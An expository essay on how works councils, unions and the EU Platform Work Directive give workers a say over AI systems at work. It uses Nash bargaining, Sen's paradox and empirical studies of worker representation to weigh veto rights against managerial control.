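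## Works councils and unions: bargaining over AI at work

If the public sets a target for reducing speeding by buses and lets drivers and managers decide how to meet it, the two groups may still disagree about tracking individual drivers. If they voted, the side with more seats would win every time. The usual alternative at work is bargaining, in which both sides have to accept the terms. Those terms depend largely on what each side would be left with if the talks failed. German law strengthens employees' position by letting the works council hold up software that could monitor them.

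### How German law divides the decision

German works councils have a right of co-determination, which means that employers need their agreement on certain matters. The Works Constitution Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, lists "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" among these matters. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains that the Federal Labour Court applies this more broadly than the wording suggests, requiring only that a device be suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer wants it for. A company that buys a dispatch program to save fuel therefore needs the council's agreement if the program's logs show which driver was late. The Act also lists the distribution of working hours over the week, so a council can co-decide on shift scheduling even if the software records nothing about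 individuals.

If the talks fail, either side can turn to a conciliation committee:

1. Each side names the same number of members, and together they choose an impartial chair. If they can't agree on one, the labour court appoints someone.
2. The committee hears both sides and votes without the chair.
3. After a tie, it resumes the discussion and votes again, this time with the chair.
4. Its ruling takes the place of an agreement. Either side has two weeks to argue in court that the committee exceeded its powers.

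The employer pays for all this. A side can't block the committee by naming no members or staying away, because the others then decide without it.

The council's veto therefore lasts only until the committee rules, but the delay can still be expensive for the employer. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns employers that a labour court can stop a rollout, or suspend a system already in use, until they complete the procedure.

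Both sides have the same number of members, so the chair usually has the deciding vote. Suppose monitoring runs from 0 (none) to 10 (constant individual tracking). The council's members want 0, the employer's want 10, and the chair would choose 6. If the council's members propose 1, the employer's can propose 10 and win, because 10 is closer to 6. If the council's members propose 5, the employer's must propose less than 7 to win. Each side does best by moving towards the chair's position, because the chair is the median voter in Black's theorem. If both sides can guess the chair's view, they have little reason to go to the committee. The Act requires the committee to consider the interests of the establishment and its employees, but it gives no formula for weighing them, and this requirement does not mention customers or patients.

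A works agreement binds the employer directly, and employees can't give up their rights under it unless the council consents. Either side can end it with three months' notice, but the old terms on co-determined matters continue until new ones replace them. This favors the side that got the better terms in the last negotiation.

### ChatGPT on private accounts

A Hamburg case from January 2024 shows a limit of this right. The employer, which Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe as a global medical technology manufacturer, published guidelines that allowed staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work. Staff who wanted to use them had to open and pay for private accounts. The group works council asked the labour court to order the company to block ChatGPT until the council had exercised its rights.

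The court refused, for reasons that Schulke and Papke give in *Germany*, an account by the law firm that won the case. The guidelines concerned how people do their work, which the employer decides, rather than their general conduct in the workplace, which is subject to co-determination. The company had no access to private accounts, so it could not use them for monitoring. The council had also shown no concrete danger to health. The council had a right to information and consultation about AI, but a breach of that right would not have justified an order to block the tool.

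The employer could still have monitored workers through the company's browsers, which recorded who visited ChatGPT. But the council had already exercised its right over those records by signing a group works agreement with the employer on browser use. An agreement about an old tool can therefore cover a new one that its negotiators never considered. This saves time, but an employer can learn much more from a log of visited pages when one of those pages is an assistant to which people describe their work.

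The ruling was an interim decision by one local court, and Schulke and Papke expect a different assessment if the employer supplies the accounts. Oddly, the ruling let the company avoid co-determination by leaving staff to pay for their own accounts, which presumably also gave the company less control over where its data went.

An agreement written for AI could allow a tool but restrict monitoring through it, for example by forbidding managers to use an assistant's logs in appraisals. The metalworkers' union IG Metall wants works councils to rule out monitoring of performance and behaviour from the start, because in its experience employees fear this most about digital assistants. The industry association Bitkom has published a guide to such agreements, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), so employers also seem to expect them to become more common.

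### Union contracts and the European directive

American workers have no works councils, so their rights over AI come mainly from union contracts. In June 2025 about 300 video game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, ratified one such contract. Under it, the company still decides whether to use AI, but it must tell the union when AI may affect the testers' work and bargain over the effects if the union asks.

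Video game performers won more control over digital replicas of themselves. In July 2025, after a strike of almost eleven months, members of their union, SAG-AFTRA, approved a contract by 95% to 5%. It requires a company to get a performer's consent before creating a digital replica of their voice or likeness, and to disclose what it will use the replica for. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

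The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. Before a platform uses an automated system, it must tell workers' representatives which main parameters the system considers and how important each one is. For a dispatch algorithm, this should reveal roughly how the company weighs waiting time against other factors. Representatives can call in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. They also take part in evaluating the system's effects at least every two years.

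Some of the directive's rules are not open to negotiation. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data on them while they are off duty, or try to predict whether they will join a union. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can demand a review of important decisions, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. Courts must presume that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

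| | German works council | ZeniMax contract | Performers' contract | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the employer uses the system | Agreement, if the system could monitor staff | Notice, and bargaining over effects on request | Each performer's consent to a replica | Information and consultation |
| If the two sides disagree | A conciliation committee decides | The company can still choose to use AI | The company can't make the replica | The platform decides, within the directive's bans |
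| Who has the right | The council, on behalf of all employees | The union | The individual performer | Workers' representatives, plus some rights for each worker |

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays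 on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. In states without a national law, most of these workers can't yet rely on the new rights against a private platform.

Germany is among the states that are late to transpose the EU Platform Work Directive. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the government had published no draft by late September but was considering whether to make platforms employ their workers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support this for food delivery, where many riders work for subcontractors. A right to negotiate with an employer does little for workers if the employer is a small subcontractor and the platform controls the algorithm.

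### What a veto is worth

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict, or recommend, what two bargainers will agree on. It starts from each side's fallback, meaning what that side gets if there is no agreement. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks:

*(employer's result − employer's fallback) × (workers' result − workers' fallback)*

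Suppose a scheduling system would produce benefits worth 100 units if staff cooperate with it. Without an agreement, the employer could impose a cruder version worth 40 units to itself and 10 to the workers. An agreement therefore creates 50 extra units, and the product of the two sides' gains is largest when they split those units equally.

| Employer | Workers | Gains over the fallbacks | Product |
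|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 30 and 20 | 600 |
| **65** | **35** | 25 and 25 | **625** |
| 60 | 40 | 20 and 30 | 600 |

If the workers can veto the cruder version, the employer has to keep its old rosters unless the two sides agree, and those rosters are worth only 20 to it. An agreement now creates 70 extra units to share, which leaves the employer with 55 and the workers with 45. The veto moves 10 units from the employer to the workers even though they never use it. The performers' right to suspend consent works the same way, because a studio that can't make new material with replicas during a strike has a worse fallback.

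Nash derived the formula from four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: no other possible agreement would be better for both sides.
- *Symmetry*: if the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- *Independence of units*: changing the zero point or unit of one side's utilities does not change the agreement.
- *Independence of other agreements*: if some agreements become impossible but the chosen one remains, it is still the solution.

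The fourth condition resembles Arrow's independence condition in name and spirit, but it concerns which agreements are possible rather than how people rank a pair of options. The proof assumes that the sides can agree on lotteries between outcomes. It uses units in which both fallbacks are 0 and the agreement with the highest product gives each side 1. No possible agreement can then have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small chance, and otherwise gave each side 1, would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. If every division with a total of up to 2 were possible, each side would get 1 by symmetry and efficiency. The real set of agreements is smaller but still includes that one, so by the fourth condition it remains the solution.

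Unlike Harsanyi's weighted sum, Nash's solution doesn't require anyone to decide how the employer's units compare with the workers', because doubling one side's units doubles every product and doesn't change which agreement is best. It therefore suits people who distrust interpersonal comparisons. But the result depends heavily on the fallbacks. Someone who thinks it unjust that the workers would get only 10 without an agreement has no reason to regard 35 as fair, because the formula starts from that 10.

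The solution also favours the side that is less afraid of the talks failing. Suppose the workers' utility is the square root of the units they gain over their fallback, so the first few units matter most to them. With the same fallbacks as in the first example, the employer then gets about 73 units and the workers 27. People with rent to pay are more likely than a large company to value gains in this way.

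Nash's formula also doesn't account for negotiations that fail. Each side knows its own fallback better than the other does and has a reason to exaggerate it. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result for a buyer and a seller who each keep their valuation of a good private. If either might value the good more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every trade that would benefit both without an outside subsidy. Strikes are one way to find out whether a side exaggerated its fallback, but they can take a long time, as the performers' strike did.

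### Whose preferences the union brings

Nash's model treats "the workers" as one person, but a union has to turn its members' wishes into a single position before it can bargain. In their 1984 book on American unions, the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued that a non-union employer learns what workers want mainly from who leaves and who accepts a job offer. It therefore adjusts its terms to the marginal worker, who is close to leaving or joining and is often young and mobile. Union leaders have to win elections, so they respond more to the typical member, who is usually older and likely to stay.

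Suppose a bus company can spend £40 a month per driver on either higher pay or longer notice of shifts. The table shows how much the notice is worth to each of seven drivers in two invented depots. The youngest drivers, who are the most likely to leave, value it least.

| | Value of longer notice to each driver (£) | Total value of notice | Total value of pay | Company's choice without a union | Majority's choice |
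|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot 1 | 5, 10, 20, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 365 | 280 | Pay | Notice |
| Depot 2 | 5, 5, 5, 45, 50, 50, 50 | 210 | 280 | Pay | Notice |

At depot 1 the union corrects a mistake, because notice is worth far more to the drivers who are tied to the job than the company could learn from those who might quit. At depot 2 the majority wins by 4 votes to 3, although pay would have been worth more in total. Neither the marginal nor the median worker reliably represents the whole group. But many features of workplace AI, such as whether a system records everyone in a room, are the same for all staff. Freeman and Medoff's case for a collective voice seems most convincing for these features, because one worker gains little by threatening to leave over them.

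People with little influence in a union's elections lose out. Young, part-time and agency workers may want something different from the typical member, and people the employer has not yet hired have no vote. A union could accept an AI system in return for a promise that nobody will be dismissed because of it, while the company simply stops replacing people who retire. Every current member would keep their job, but there would be fewer jobs for people looking for work.

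A majority can also turn the union against some of the workers it represents. In 1944 the US Supreme Court heard the case of Bester William Steele, a Black railway fireman. The union that bargained for him excluded Black workers and had negotiated terms that pushed them out of their jobs. The court ruled that a union with the exclusive right to bargain for a group must represent everyone in it fairly. German law gives small groups of employees a more modest protection. Any employee can propose a topic to the works council, and if 5% of the workforce support the proposal, the council must discuss it within two months.

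In his 1996 book on who owns companies, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that disagreement of this kind helps explain why investors own most large firms, when workers, customers or suppliers could. Investors largely want the same thing, a higher return, whereas workers differ in their pay, skills, age and plans. As workers' interests diverge, decisions take longer, factions and majority cycles become more likely, and a controlling group is more likely to choose badly for everyone else. Where employees do own firms, as in law partnerships, they tend to do similar work and often share profits by simple rules.

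Hansmann's argument is about ownership, which covers every decision a firm makes. A works council co-decides on only a few topics, so the cost of making decisions collectively should be lower. Hansmann also weighed that cost against the cost of leaving people to deal with a firm they don't control, which may be large when an AI system monitors staff. His argument is still a good reason to expect trouble if one body has to speak for a hospital's porters, nurses and software engineers on every feature of an AI tool.

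### The case for letting managers decide

German employers want to narrow works councils' rights. *Arbeitgeber*, in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, reports their federation's proposals of September 2026, which include setting deadlines for negotiations and letting employers act alone provisionally in especially urgent cases. The federation's president, Rainer Dulger, argued that if firms lose orders and delay digitalisation, jobs are eventually at risk too. The law firm Luther says some works councils obstruct software on principle and use their rights for their own sake.

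Employers can argue for leaving decisions about workplace AI to managers even where works councils behave well. Nobody can write a contract that foresees everything an AI system will do, especially when the vendor changes it every few weeks. Someone has to decide how to respond to each change, and a manager can do so the same day. The manager also answers for the results, whereas a committee may spread responsibility so widely that nobody bears it. Managers hear from customers, who have no seat on the works council. If a manager decides badly, staff can leave and customers can go elsewhere.

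Delay can also eliminate the gains workers hoped to win. In the example with a veto, the two sides had 100 units to share. If months of negotiation reduce that to 80, Nash's solution gives the employer 45 and the workers 35. The workers then get the same amount as they would have without the veto, and the employer gets 20 units less than it would have.

The threat of bargaining may prevent the investment. Suppose a system costs the employer 60 and produces 100, but only if staff agree to use it. If the two sides negotiate after the employer has paid, neither gets anything without an agreement, so they split the 100 equally. The employer receives 50 for a system that cost 60. An employer who foresees this will not buy the system, and both sides lose their share of the 40 it would have gained them. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

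Much of this is a stronger argument for better procedures than for managerial control. Bargaining before the purchase solves the hold-up problem, because the two sides can then split the 40 and gain 20 each. An agreement can also allow routine updates and require new talks only when an update changes what the system records. Deadlines would reduce the harm from delay without removing the council's say. A power to act alone in emergencies is harder to accept for monitoring than for something reversible like a temporary roster, because managers will remember what they saw in the logs after the monitoring ends. The argument about leaving is weak for anyone with few other jobs to choose from.

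Works councils are also hard to blame for the pace of the whole economy, since only 7% of German establishments have one, according to the same newspaper report, which cites an employer-friendly institute. These establishments are mostly large, and their councils represent about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall* reports the union's reply that councils protect employees' health and rights and need strengthening. The governing coalition wants to make it easier and quicker to introduce AI while respecting co-determination, and Covington notes that the coalition expects unions and employers to develop proposals. By December they had agreed on a joint position about AI's economic opportunities but not about co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

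### When each group controls its own unit

Letting each group decide about its own area may not remove the need for bargaining. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this approach can conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose a hospital has one AI recorder that transcribes staff conversations. It can go to the nurses' unit (x), the doctors' ward (y) or neither (z).

| Group | First | Second | Third |
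|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | z (neither) | x (nurses' unit) | y (doctors' ward) |
| Doctors | x (nurses' unit) | y (doctors' ward) | z (neither) |

The nurses would rather have no recorder. If there must be one, they want it where they can see when it is on, not on a ward they visit several times a day. The doctors want a record of what people say at handovers. They think most mistakes happen in the nurses' unit, but they would take the recorder themselves rather than have none.

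If each group decides only whether the recorder goes in its own unit or in neither, the nurses put neither (z) above their unit (x), and the doctors put their ward (y) above neither. Together these choices rank y above x. But both groups prefer x to y, so the Pareto condition ranks x above y, which creates a cycle. In practice, the nurses refuse the recorder and the doctors accept it, so it ends up in the doctors' ward, although both groups would rather have it in the nurses' unit.

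Sen proved that no rule can accept every combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, give each of at least two people the final say over one pair of options, and always avoid cycles. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, so replacing majority voting with the Borda rule or a sum of utilities does not avoid the problem. A rule that accepts every combination of rankings and never produces cycles must sometimes override either a person's control over their own affairs or a preference that everyone shares.

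The nurses and doctors can sign a contract in which the nurses agree to take the recorder and the doctors give up their claim to it. Both groups then get x, which they prefer to y. In Nash's terms, y is the fallback, which the groups' rights determine. Bargaining often improves on the fallback for both sides, which is a good reason to let groups trade their rights instead of only exercising them.

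However, the contract has to be enforceable. The nurses still like z best, so once the recorder is in their unit, they have a reason to leave it switched off. The doctors could check the recordings, but that would be a new form of monitoring, and the nurses might not have signed if they had expected it. The contract also binds nurses who voted against it, and it affects patients, who had no part in the deal but whose conversations the recorder picks up.

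The contract doesn't refute the theorem either. It reaches x because the nurses waive their right to refuse, and some rights exist so that people can't bargain them away. The directive's ban on processing private conversations, for example, would still apply even if a platform's couriers had agreed to the processing in exchange for higher pay. Sen also doubted that people would always want such contracts. A nurse might prefer that the doctors not have the recorder and still think that the doctors' ward is none of her business. She would then refuse to trade over it, and the recorder would stay there.

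### What worker representation changes

Early research suggested that worker representation had large effects on productivity. In 1978 Charles Brown and James Medoff estimated that unionised factories in the United States were more than 20% more productive than others. In 2012 Steffen Mueller estimated that German establishments with a works council were 6.4% more productive than those without one. Both studies compared workplaces with and without representation, after adjusting for measurable differences such as size and capital. Better-run firms may be more likely to have representation, so these figures could overstate its effect.

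Changes in the law allow better comparisons. German stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while most small ones founded later did not. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded on either side of that date and found no effect of worker directors on wages or on the share of income that went to workers. Firms with worker directors invested more, if anything, which is the opposite of what the hold-up problem predicts.

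Jäger and Schoefer, with Jarkko Harju, then studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers a voice in the leadership of firms with at least 150 employees. They compared these firms with smaller ones before and after the change. Workers were no less likely to quit, and job quality improved slightly at most. Productivity, capital per worker and firms' chances of survival rose a little. In interviews and surveys, people described representation mainly as a way to share information. These studies concern workers' seats in company leadership, almost always a minority of the seats, so they are weaker evidence about works councils that can block a system.

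John DiNardo and David Lee compared American workplaces where a union narrowly won a recognition election with those where it narrowly lost, which should otherwise be similar. Between 1984 and 1999, winning had small effects on business survival, employment and productivity, and almost no effect on wages. Sean Wang and Samuel Young later extended the comparison to elections with wider margins and found that unionisation reduced employment and made workplaces more likely to close, especially in manufacturing. This seems to be partly because companies with several sites shifted work away from the unionised one. That supports the employers' warning about jobs, but it also shows how being able to move work elsewhere gives a company a better fallback in bargaining.

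Representation can also protect some workers more than others. E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider studied large German firms where workers hold half the seats on the supervisory board. When an industry declined, these firms protected their white-collar and skilled manual workers from layoffs. The employees in effect paid for this insurance with wages about 3.3% lower. Unskilled manual workers got no such protection, which fits Freeman and Medoff's picture of an institution that serves its typical members.

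The evidence is mixed on whether workplaces with employee representation use more technology. Using a 2016 survey of German establishments, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that those with a works council had less digital technology on average, though councils seemed to encourage it where much of the work was physically demanding. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini examined more than 20,000 establishments in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and software for data analysis. Representatives may resist tools that monitor workers but welcome tools that lift heavy loads. However, neither study can rule out that the kinds of firms that use more technology are also the kinds that tend to have representatives.

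There is less direct evidence about AI. An OECD survey of 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries found that those whose employers consulted workers about new technology were more likely to report that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. Consultation may not be the cause, since good employers may both consult workers and introduce AI in ways that benefit them. A stronger test would compare similar workplaces just before and after their representatives gained a say over AI. The Platform Work Directive may soon make such a test possible, because platforms now face its rules in some countries but not in others.
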